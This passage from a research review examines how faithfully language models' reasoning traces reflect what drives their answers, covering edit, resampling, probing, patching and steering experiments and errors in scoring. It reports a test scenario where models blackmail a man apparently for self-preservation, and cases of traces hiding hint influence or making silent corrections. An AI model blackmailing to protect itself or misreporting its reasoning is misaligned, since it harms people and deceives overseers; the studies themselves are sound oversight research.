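|---|---|---|
| Vulcan | Vulcan | 0.10 |
| Neptune | Neptune | 0.90 |
| Neptune | Vulcan | 0.34 |
| Vulcan | Neptune | 0.66 |

The three effects are

total effect = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80

direct effect = 0.34 − 0.10 = 0.24

indirect effect = 0.66 − 0.10 = 0.56

As with the hints, the direct effect is measured with the old trace kept in place, and the indirect effect is measured by changing only the trace. Since 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70, 70 per cent of the effect passes through the trace.

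The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the new trace raises the probability by 0.56 whichever question it accompanies, but they don't always. Suppose the probability of a yes rises from 0.10 to 0.90 only when both the question and the trace mention Neptune. The total effect is still 0.80, but the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the probability can't rise without the new trace. If either change were enough by itself, each effect would be 0.80 and they would add up to twice the total.

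Paul and colleagues studied twelve models and measured each effect as a loss of accuracy. On the math word problems of GSM8K, ChatGPT's indirect effect was 56 points and its direct effect was 1 point, while GPT-4's were 21 and 30. The more capable model therefore relied less on its trace, as in the 2023 experiments. On StrategyQA, the source of the question about Poseidon, GPT-4 relied more on its trace than ChatGPT did, with an indirect effect of 40 points compared with 15.

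A small indirect effect is hard to interpret. If a question is about Vulcan and the trace is about Neptune, a person would notice the mismatch, and GPT-4 may have detected it too. The model would then have processed the trace and rejected it, which is different from never using traces.

### Edits with a known consequence

When a reasoning trace is ordinary prose, it is often unclear how an edit should change the answer. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoided this problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate steps. In one task, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight items as true or false, and the grade is the weighted total. An experimenter who flips one item can therefore calculate what the new grade should be. The other tasks were checking a claim through a list of yes/no questions,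 checking a statement against a table, and following a short Python program step by step to predict its output.

The study tested 12 models. It first checked whether each answer followed from the model's own steps. It then edited the steps, kept the original input, and checked whether the new answer followed from the edited steps. In chemistry grading, the share of cases that passed both checks was on average 18 percentage points lower than the share that passed the first. The average gap was 24 points for claims and 24 for programs. For tables it was only 7 points, but most answers there had already failed the first check.

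The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the widest gap. On the programs, 74 per cent of its answers agreed with its own steps, but only 17 per cent agreed with edited steps. It behaved much like the invented model with the hidden guess. A large model can presumably work out what a short program does from the code alone, without using the steps. In chemistry grading, where the model has to add up the items to get the grade, the strongest models had gaps of only about 6 to 13 points.

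One might defend a model that ignores a false step, since its answer is then right. But Somov and colleagues also corrected steps that the models had got wrong, and the models followed these corrections less often than they followed edits that introduced errors. If resistance to errors were the whole explanation, the result should have been the reverse. (The corrected cases all come from questions on which the model had already made a mistake, so they may simply have been harder.)

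Most of the gap disappeared when the model passed its steps to an external tool that applied the rule. This suggests that models sometimes fail to follow an edit because they misapply the rule. But the tool also prevents the model from answering straight from the input, so the improvement does not show which problem was more common.

### Planted arguments and silent corrections

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) planted whole arguments instead of single steps. For each of 7,186 problems, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers put this argument at the start of the tested model's thinking, as if that model had written it, and let the model continue. They tested 12 open reasoning models on seven kinds of task, including mathematics, code and legal decisions.

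To pass, a model had to produce consistent output both with and without the planted passage. Output was consistent if the reasoning and the answer took the same position, or if the output identified what was wrong when the position changed. The passage also had to have causal influence, meaning that it changed the position in the model's later reasoning or in its answer. The test counted only cases in which the passage opposed the model's original position.

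The models failed in 49.7 per cent of cases. Most failures were inconsistencies after the planted passage rather than a lack of influence. Some models made what Han and colleagues call silent corrections, in which the answer departs from the preceding reasoning without the model mentioning the change. The pass rate was 24 per cent for code and 28 per cent for mathematics, but 70 per cent for legal decisions. A flawed legal argument can usually be continued to a defensible conclusion, whereas a wrong number in a calculation must be corrected somewhere for the answer to be right.

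The requirement of causal influence is too strict in one respect. A model that returns to its original answer fails, even if its trace identifies the flaw in the planted passage and so openly describes what the model did with the argument. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) likewise treats recovery from a planted contradiction as unfaithful, in an audit of only 30 traces. A silent correction is a better sign of a misleading trace, because the reader sees an argument for one answer followed by a different answer.

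### Training on right answers

Fu and colleagues found that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning usually depended on their traces, but they were comparing different models. Comparisons between versions of the same model suggest that reinforcement learning reduces this dependence. When developers added reinforcement learning to a version of MiMo-7B that had learned from worked examples, its pass rate on RFEval fell from 60 to 46 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the rate fell from 61 to 51 per cent.

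Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, followed a single model through this kind of training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, rewarding it according to its final answers, and measured the causal importance of reasoning, or CIR, before and after. CIR extends the truncation test to every token of the trace:

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

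The sum runs over all T tokens of the trace. The model's final answer has probability pₖ when the trace stops after k tokens and p_T when it is complete. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. A CIR near zero therefore means the answer was about as likely at the beginning of the trace as at the end.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 tasks it ended below 0.1. Yu and colleagues also measured whether the text was sufficient to determine an answer. They removed the stated answer from the trace and had GPT-4o mini answer from the rest, once with the question and once without it. A trace passed if the two answers matched. This score fell on 17 tasks. In Shmueli's terms, it tests the trace as a description, because it measures whether the text gives a reader enough to follow, regardless of what the original model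 did.

The researchers then trained the model again without letting it write a trace. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, it did about as well as the version that wrote traces. On the other tasks, the version that wrote traces was 18 points more accurate. This comparison does not rely on editing any text, so it is good evidence that the scores were low because the model did not need the reasoning.

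Two changes to training raised CIR. On eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero, the researchers first trained the model to imitate 64 worked solutions from o3-mini. After reinforcement learning, CIR reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the worked solutions, and accuracy was higher too. Adding CIR to the reward also raised CIR without reducing accuracy. But that reward only encourages the model to let its answer depend on the text, which it could do without reporting its reasons more accurately.

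### Erasing a step from the model

Information deleted from a trace, such as the 13 in the triangle trace, may still be stored in the network. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the network instead of the text. For each sentence of a trace, they retrained a copy of the model to make it less likely to produce that sentence. They adjusted only a part of each layer that earlier research had linked to storing facts. They then asked the copy to answer the question without writing a trace. If unlearning any of the sentences changed the answer, they counted the trace as faithful.

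Retraining could simply have damaged the model, so the researchers checked the retrained copies on 20 other questions from the same dataset. On average, the copies gave the original model's answer at least 94.8 per cent of the time, and their scores on general exam questions hardly changed.

Tutek and colleagues tested four models on four datasets. In 12 of the 16 combinations, retraining the model to erase a step changed the answer more often than planting a mistake in the text did. For Llama 3 8B on ARC Challenge, the figures were 40 and 16 per cent. They regard their score as a lower bound on faithfulness, because an unchanged answer may mean that the trace was unfaithful, but it may also mean that the retraining missed its target or that the model had another way to reach the same answer.

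The copy answers without a trace, so this experiment cannot show that the written text affected the answer. It tests whether the model relied on the knowledge that the text states, which is closer to testing whether the trace is an accurate report than whether the answer causally depends on it. A trace can have one of these properties without the other. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applies both unlearning and filler to traces that left out a hint. For Llama 3.2 3B, erasing a step changed the answer in at least half of the testable cases. Gemma 3 4B was more sensitive to filler and less sensitive to unlearning.

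Tutek and colleagues also asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the answer. The ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of erasing those steps, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading.

### Text the model would not have written

Most of these experiments give a model text it would probably never have produced. If a sentence in someone else's style, or one that doesn't fit what came before, has no effect on the answer, the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model's own reasoning has no effect either.

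*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences inserted into a model's trace with sentences the model produced at that point itself. In the test scenario, models sometimes blackmail a man over an affair, apparently to protect themselves. The researchers tried to deter them by inserting sentences that, for example, expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model's traces in other runs. All had average effects close to zero. The researchers then let the model continue its own trace many times from the same point and kept the continuations that happened to express the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence they eliminated blackmail altogether.

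This technique, called resampling, is close to a randomised trial. The traces are identical up to the chosen point, and chance determines which sentence the model writes next. Any systematic difference in what follows is therefore an effect of that sentence. It may not be an effect of the doubt alone, since a sentence that expresses doubt may also mention a different plan.

Resampling also exposes a weakness of truncation. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) discusses a question about how many binary digits are needed for the hexadecimal number 66666. The model starts by multiplying five digits by four, which would give 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Suppose the model then writes that it should check its answer by converting the number, and the conversion leads it to 19. If an experimenter stops the trace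 just after this plan, the model will still answer 20, so the plan seems to contribute nothing and the later arithmetic seems to account for the whole correction. But the model might not have done the arithmetic without the plan.

Bogdan and colleagues instead continue the trace 100 times from just after a sentence and 100 times from just before it, then compare the final answers. From the second group, they use only the runs in which the replacement sentence has a different meaning. They measure the sentence's importance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers. They applied this to 20 traces in which a 14-billion-parameter model worked on difficult mathematics problems. Calculations had seemed most important when the researchers forced an early answer, but with resampling the most important sentences were the ones where the model made a plan, expressed uncertainty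 or reconsidered an earlier step.

A model may also restate an idea after an experimenter has removed it. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace, and counted the attempts this took. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts. A reader would naturally take these statements as the motive, yet removing them made almost no difference to whether the model blackmailed anyone. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect.

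The method takes a lot of computation. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, and testing every sentence of such a trace would take 14,400 continuations. The method also needs a model whose answers vary, because there are no differences to explain if the model always gives the same answer. Bogdan and colleagues therefore chose problems that their model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time.

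### Dependence for other reasons

Even natural edits can show that an answer depends on a trace that doesn't explain it. Macar and colleagues took 40 exam questions on which a hint, a professor's supposed opinion, had made a model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question they found a trace that never mentioned the professor, so a reader would not learn from it what had influenced the answer. They moved the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. Models wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often when they had seen the hint.

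*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the thinking of three open reasoning models and checked whether an expected element disappeared from their responses. The study collected 45,000 responses to 50 queries.

A trace can also affect an answer through something other than its stated meaning. The model may copy the conclusion in the last line and ignore the argument for it. It may respond to confident wording, or benefit from the extra computation a longer trace allows. Planting a mistake in the trace doesn't by itself rule out any of these possibilities, but paraphrasing the trace or replacing it with filler can rule out some of them for a particular model and task.

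The edited triangle trace has a similar limit. Even if the model answers 31 cm every time the line reads 196, it may have recalled the 13 in the original run and written 169 only because that is 13 squared. A model that added 25 and 144 and then took the square root could respond to the edit in the same way. The two models differ in what they had already computed when they wrote 169.

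## Tests that look inside the network

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined what happens inside the network on tasks like this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to Anthropic's summary, the network runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates the sum roughly, and the other works out the last digit exactly. If the estimate were between 90 and 98, for example, a last digit of 5 would leave only 95. But when asked how it got 95, the model describes the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

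The model's account describes the arithmetic correctly, since carrying the 1 does give 95, but it is a wrong explanation of what the network did. The model gave this account after its answer, so it is not a reasoning trace. If the model had written out the carrying first, the written digits might have become part of the calculation. Anthropic suggests that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations people have written, but has to develop its own way of calculating them internally.

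Nobody could have discovered this from the text. A network that had memorised a table of sums would also answer 95, as would one that carried the 1. Either could have learned to describe carrying, and asking it more questions would only produce more text. Editing a trace has a similar limit, as the altered triangle trace showed. To find out what the network has already worked out when it writes a line, researchers have to examine its internal values.

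### Probes, patches and graphs

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer computes numbers called activations for that token, usually thousands of them. A mechanism called attention lets the computation for one token use the activations of earlier tokens, including those in the question and the trace. The activations in the last layer determine what the model writes next.

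A probe is a simple statistical model that predicts something from activations, such as whether the model will eventually answer yes or no. Researchers record the activations at a fixed point, for instance just before the trace begins, on several hundred questions. One way to build the probe is to average the activations over the questions that the model went on to answer with yes, do the same for no, and subtract:

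w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result, w, is a direction, and the probe is more likely to predict yes for a new question if the activations point in that direction. Researchers often score a probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen yes case above a randomly chosen no case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A probe is a predictive model in Shmueli's sense. Its success shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but the network may not use that information. Similarly, the length of an auction could help forecast a price without affecting it.

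In activation patching, the experimenter intervenes by copying activations from one run of the network into another and observing what changes. Suppose the model also solves the problem for a triangle with legs of 9 cm and 12 cm, whose hypotenuse is 15 cm. The experimenter could copy the activations from where 15 appears in that trace to where 13 appears in the original. The original text would still contain 13, but if the network relied on the activations stored there, it should now add 5, 12 and 15 and answer 32 cm.

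Researchers can also change a single concept inside a model. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state where Dallas is, they found an internal representation of Texas. After they replaced it with one of California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

An attribution graph maps a single run of a model. Researchers break the model's activations into features, patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and then link the features that contributed to one another and to the output. Anthropic says the aim is to "trace the chain of intermediate steps" from prompt to response. When Claude wrote a trace for a problem involving the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the square root of 64, as the trace implied. When Claude wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no evidence that it had. When given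 a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it.

Failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so the cosine calculation could have been in the part it missed. Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words also took several hours, and a trace can run to thousands of words.

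### Does a written step carry its content to the answer?

Like a text edit, a patch is easiest to interpret when the experimenter can predict the new answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, designed lookup tasks for this purpose. Each prompt lists facts about made-up names, so the model cannot recall the answer from training. To give an invented example, a prompt might list "The mentor of Bari is Tolu" and "The rival of Tolu is Menk", then ask for the rival of Bari's mentor. The model writes each step and then the answer, so it should write Tolu and then Menk. The real tasks took two to six steps.

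For every step, the researchers made a second version of the prompt with one fact changed. In the example, Bari's mentor might become Sefa, whose rival is Dorn. They ran the model on this version and saved the activations from where it wrote Sefa. Then, in the original run, they put the saved activations where it had written Tolu and let the model continue. If the answer depends on the content of that step, it should change to Dorn. Any other wrong answer would suggest that the patch had merely disturbed the network.

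The researchers also made an ordinary text edit to the same steps, replacing the written "Tolu" with "Sefa". The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on runs where its original answer was correct and in the required format.

| What the researchers changed | How often the answer changed to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| The written text of the step | 88.2% |
| The activations at the step | 76.9% |
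| The activations at the original fact in the prompt | 83% |
| The activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| The activations after the model had given its answer | 0% |

As a further control, they inserted a name from an unrelated problem, and the model gave that name as its answer in only 1 to 15 per cent of cases. Patching a step was nearly as effective as patching the fact behind it. The ratio of 76.9 to 83 is about 93 per cent, although the paper gives 96. For most steps, then, what the network stored while writing the name affected the answer. The effect occurred only in the early and middle layers and had disappeared by layer 20 of 36.

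On matched cases, the text edit produced the predicted answer 11.4 percentage points more often than the patch. In 111 cases only the text edit did so, and in 14 only the patch did. The gap was 20 points on two-step problems but less than 7 on six-step ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the trace, because a model may respond to an altered transcript by rereading it.

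Part of the gap may come from the patching procedure itself. The patch replaces the activations in one layer, while the original name remains in the text and in the layers below. Even patching the fact in the prompt failed in 17 per cent of cases, so the procedure doesn't always transfer the content. If such failures contribute to the gap, the true overstatement is smaller than 11 points.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended on its steps much less as the problems became longer. Its score under patching fell from 68 per cent on two-step problems to 30 per cent on six-step ones, while Qwen3-4B stayed between 75 and 79 per cent. Reading the steps would not have revealed this decline, because the researchers kept only runs with correct answers and properly formatted steps. Only 120 of the smaller model's 250 runs qualified, so the figure for the longest problems may be based on few cases.

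### Edits that change how the network works

Text edits can also make a step seem less important than it was. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, adds three-digit numbers. To add 111 and 435, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. They changed the 511 in the second sum to 611 and checked whether the model continued with 641.

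Across five steps of the trace, the next number changed to match the edit in 39.3 per cent of cases on average. In the final step, the model only had to copy the sum it had just written. When that sum was altered, the model copied the altered version about half the time and gave the original answer the other half.

When the researchers let the model continue after an edit, it usually corrected the error explicitly, doing so in 44 of the 60 continuations they inspected by hand. In others it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. For example, after an edit replaced 175 with 500 in the sum 252 + 175, the model wrote 252 + 500 − 325, which also equals 427.

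Kang and colleagues suspected that the altered number was changing how the network used the trace. To test this, they recorded the network's attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) in unedited runs on 20 other problems. They then made the network use these patterns while it processed an altered trace. On the second sum, the network followed the edit in 73.3 per cent of cases, up from 21.1 per cent. With patterns from edited runs, it did so in only 14.7 per cent.

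So the network probably does rely on the 511 in an ordinary run. When the number is wrong, it shifts its attention elsewhere, and an experimenter who saw only the text would conclude that the step had never mattered. This shift may also have lowered scores in the text-editing experiments described earlier, such as Qwen3-235B's low score on short programs. But forcing an attention pattern on the network is also artificial, and the effect was mostly weaker in the few other steps that showed it.

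When an edit makes the network reach the answer another way, the experiment still correctly measures the edit's effect, but it is weak evidence of what the network did before the edit.

The errors from text edits are therefore in opposite directions in the two studies. This may be because a network trained on arithmetic can easily detect that 111 + 400 is not 611, while a made-up name doesn't look wrong by itself.

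### Answers that form early

A model that recalled the triangle's perimeter before writing its first line would have committed to the answer early. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early commitment in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models yes/no questions, such as whether a sentence about a sports player was plausible, and probed the activations at the last token before the trace.

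The AUC was above 0.98 with every model for questions about anachronisms and acceptable social behaviour, but between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction. Writing a trace generally improved accuracy most on logical deduction, which suggests that the models worked out more of those answers while writing.

A good probe may detect a property of the question, such as an impossible date, that later leads to the answer, so it doesn't prove that the network has settled on an answer. Cox and colleagues found signs of this in the anachronism task, where the direction was related to words like "impossible" rather than to the option labels.

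They therefore tested whether the direction affected the answer, using a method called steering. They added a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt, pushing the model towards the opposite answer. As a control, they pushed equally hard in random directions. Pushing along w changed more answers than pushing in random directions in every combination of model and task.

Steering often changed the trace as well. In one case the model wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player, which made a false conclusion seem to follow. In others it stated true premises and then gave an answer that contradicted them, so the argument in the trace could not have produced that answer. However, the researchers were still adding w while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed the answer directly rather than by changing an earlier commitment. Steering had little effect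 in the one reasoning model they tested.

The probes were almost perfect on anachronisms, yet every model changed its answer more than half the time when the researchers substituted an incorrect trace. An answer can therefore be predictable in advance and still causally depend on the content of the trace.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success steering reasoning models in *Therefore I am. I Think*. Before the first word of reasoning, probes could predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of tasks. The early prediction agreed with the decision at the end of the trace more than 80 per cent of the time. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the task and the direction. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true/false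 task reversed no decisions.

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool adjusted the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. After researchers steered the model by changing its activations, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that the tool was for volume, and that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100". The steering caused the tool call, but the trace gives a different reason for it.

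*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes hint tests from cases in which the model commits to an answer before it writes its reasoning, and the reasoning doesn't change that answer. In these cases nobody plants an answer, and the written reasoning is often sound.

Larger models can also commit to an answer early, depending on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared a probe with another language model that read the trace so far and reported whether it indicated an answer. On MMLU exam questions, the probe could predict the final answer from near the beginning of the trace, well before the model reading the trace could. On the graduate-level questions of GPQA-Diamond, both started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between their rates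 of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps writing as if undecided after its answer has become readable. They also found that passages of backtracking or sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially at some point. Such passages are therefore not always performative, although they did not reliably occur at the same point as the shifts.

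In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) located where in a trace the model's answer becomes stable. They cut traces after each sentence, asked the model for its answer, and recorded its confidence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. It came after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace in a Gemma 4 model and after 43 to 68 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B. Probes could identify the stages of this process from the model's activations. Stopping soon after the boundary shortened traces by up to 55 per cent with little loss of accuracy.

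The researchers call the sentences after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning they don't affect the answer. To test this, they altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces for competition mathematics. When they altered 20 per cent of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent when they altered numbers after it. When they altered half the numbers, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent.

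The comparison is biased towards their conclusion, because they removed the rest of the trace when they altered the earlier part, but kept the earlier part intact when they altered the rest. If later errors can change the answer in 28 per cent of runs, the later text sometimes affects the answer. A model that checks its work and finds no mistake will keep the same answer, but the check could have changed it if there had been a mistake.

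### Which steps and concepts matter

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how the influence of a step varies with its position. They corrupted a step, deleted everything after it, and compared the model's confidence in the correct answer before and after:

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

LD is the standardised gap between the model's raw scores for the correct answer and the best alternative. An NLDD of 100 means the corruption has eliminated the model's preference for the correct answer. A negative value means the corruption has made the model more confident.

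On GSM8K word problems, the average NLDD was about 97 for Llama 3.1 8B, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 61 for Gemma 2 9B. On logic puzzles about imaginary creatures, Gemma answered 99 per cent correctly but had an NLDD of −52, meaning it was more confident with a corrupted, shortened trace than with its full one.

Ye and colleagues report that influence peaks 70 to 85 per cent of the way through a trace and then declines. But by the step counts they list, the peak falls within that range in only three of the nine combinations of model and task, and in two of the others it comes at the very last step. Deleting the later steps also makes the scores harder to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that a low score may mean either that the model doesn't rely on the corrupted step or that the steps before it were already enough.

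In a bracket-matching task, a probe could read the current nesting depth from Gemma's activations with 82 per cent accuracy, yet Gemma solved none of the problems. The trace states the depth at every step, so the probe may simply have detected the number just written. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the network contains information it fails to use.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the concepts active when a model answers directly with those active when it answers after a trace. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then removed the features common to both runs from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

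Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features)

Removing the shared features had a large effect, whereas removing the same number of other active features had almost none. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. When overlap was above the median, the effect was above its median in 54 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. For a question about Chinese folk art, some features that affected the answer corresponded to nothing in the trace, and some of what the trace discussed did not appear among the most active features.

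This is good evidence that similar internal states can differ in what they cause. It is weaker evidence about the trace, because the direct run doesn't contain one. A network that computed its answer first and then generated a justification could have the same concepts active in both runs, and removing them would still lower the answer's probability. The test can show that the answer depends on certain concepts, but not that it depends on the written steps.

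### Doubts about the tools

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested so many regions of its brain that some seemed to respond by chance, which the researchers had deliberately not corrected for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that studies of neural networks have a similar problem, because several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks whose weights are random.

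In one demonstration, a probe on a language network with random weights could partly distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones. The network had learned nothing about films or language, but even random calculations preserve some information about the input words, and a probe can learn to use it. Earlier researchers had applied sparse autoencoders, the tool that Wang and colleagues use, to random networks and found apparently meaningful features.

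*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and comparing the results. To check a finding of early commitment, researchers could give the copy the same questions and train a probe on it to predict the real model's answers. If this probe did nearly as well as the original probe, the original might have been detecting the wording of the questions rather than a decision.

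Interventions are more reliable but can mislead in a different way, because a network may have several routes to an answer, each sufficient by itself. Blocking one route can have no effect even if the network normally uses it. A patch can also activate a route that is normally idle and make it seem important. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's test is less vulnerable to these problems than most, because a patch has to produce one particular made-up name. Even so, a successful patch shows only that the stored content can determine the answer, and the network may have used that content even if the patch fails.

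Most of the evidence also comes from small models and artificial tasks. Outside researchers can examine activations only in models whose weights are available, and larger models cost more to run. Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, copied features from runs prompted with worked solutions into runs without them. This raised the probability of the correct answer to mathematics problems in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million.

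The experiments that changed activations mostly used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Even among these small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B responded very differently to longer problems, so we can't safely generalize from either to a model a hundred times larger. Boppana and colleagues studied much larger models on realistic exam questions, but they read the activations without changing them, so their probes show when an answer becomes predictable but not what produces it.

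## Errors in how faithfulness is scored

Faithfulness is a construct in Shmueli's sense, so every score for it measures a stand-in, such as how often a trace mentions a hint or how often an answer changes after an edit. Shmueli writes that researchers who want to explain need a "reliable and valid instrument". An instrument is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. This is hard to check for traces because, as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody has a gold standard. A gold standard would require knowing the model's real reasoning.

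A score can go wrong because of who judges the traces, which cases the researchers include, or what the test measures.

### The judge

When a hint test produces thousands of traces, researchers leave it to a program or another language model to decide whether each trace acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, had three classifiers label the same 10,276 traces from 12 open models, all from cases where the model had switched to a hinted wrong answer. The first classifier searched the text for 38 patterns, such as a mention of the professor's suggestion. The second ran the same search, then passed any trace without a match to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote. The third was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

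The pattern search found an acknowledgement in 74.4 per cent of cases, the search with the panel in 82.6 per cent, and Sonnet in 69.7 per cent. The admission rates given earlier for these 12 models were Sonnet's. The table compares them with the panel's. (Young's hint-by-hint figures for the pattern search alone average about 82 per cent, which doesn't match his total, so they are not included.)

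| Hint | Search with panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (a professor's opinion) | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Consistency (the model's earlier answer) | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |

For the professor hint, the panel method counted 883 traces as acknowledgements that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet counted only 2 that the panel method rejected. The two agreed on 56.5 per cent of these cases, but they would have agreed on about 53.7 per cent by chance, given how often each said yes. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore

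κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Many of the disputed traces follow this pattern: the model notes that the professor suggested B, then writes that its own analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The search counts this as an acknowledgement because the trace mentions the professor. Sonnet doesn't, because the trace gives the analysis as the reason for the answer. Young calls the two criteria mention and dependence, and considers both defensible.

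Dependence is the better criterion for a causal account, because the hint decided these answers, apart from chance switches. A trace that mentions the professor but attributes the answer to an independent analysis gets the cause wrong. It is less certain that Sonnet applied the criterion correctly, since Young had no human labels to check its judgments against. Sonnet also counted a trace as acknowledging the metadata hint when the trace said only that an option fitted the "expected format", which seems lenient.

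The choice of judge reverses one finding in Young's comparison of the 12 models. Models were least likely to admit deferring to their own earlier answer or to an expert when Sonnet was the judge. The panel found that they acknowledged the expert more often than any other hint and metadata least often, which is closer to what Young had expected. Both counts can be right, because the models nearly always mentioned the expert but often didn't credit him with the answer.

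The rankings of models change too. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the panel, at 98.9 per cent, but seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3 per cent. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth under the panel to third under Sonnet. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, but with so few models the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

Other hint studies have the same weakness. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, the judge's labels matched the researchers' 80 per cent of the time, so if all its errors went in one direction on a similar sample, the result would shift by 20 points. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left hint tests out of its comparison of metrics for this reason.

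### The sample

Even a judge that scores every trace correctly can produce a misleading average if the traces are unrepresentative. Some analyses include only traces that led to a correct answer. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) worked out how this affects the score.

Let A be 1 if the model's answer follows an edit and 0 if it doesn't, and let C be 1 if its original answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. Over all cases, the share that follow the edit is E(A), the average of A. Among the correct cases it is E(AC) / E(C). The difference is

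E(AC) / E(C) − E(A) = [E(AC) − E(A)E(C)] / E(C) = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance, Cov(A, C), is positive when the model follows edits more often on questions it answers correctly. The formula is only algebra, so it requires no assumptions about the model.

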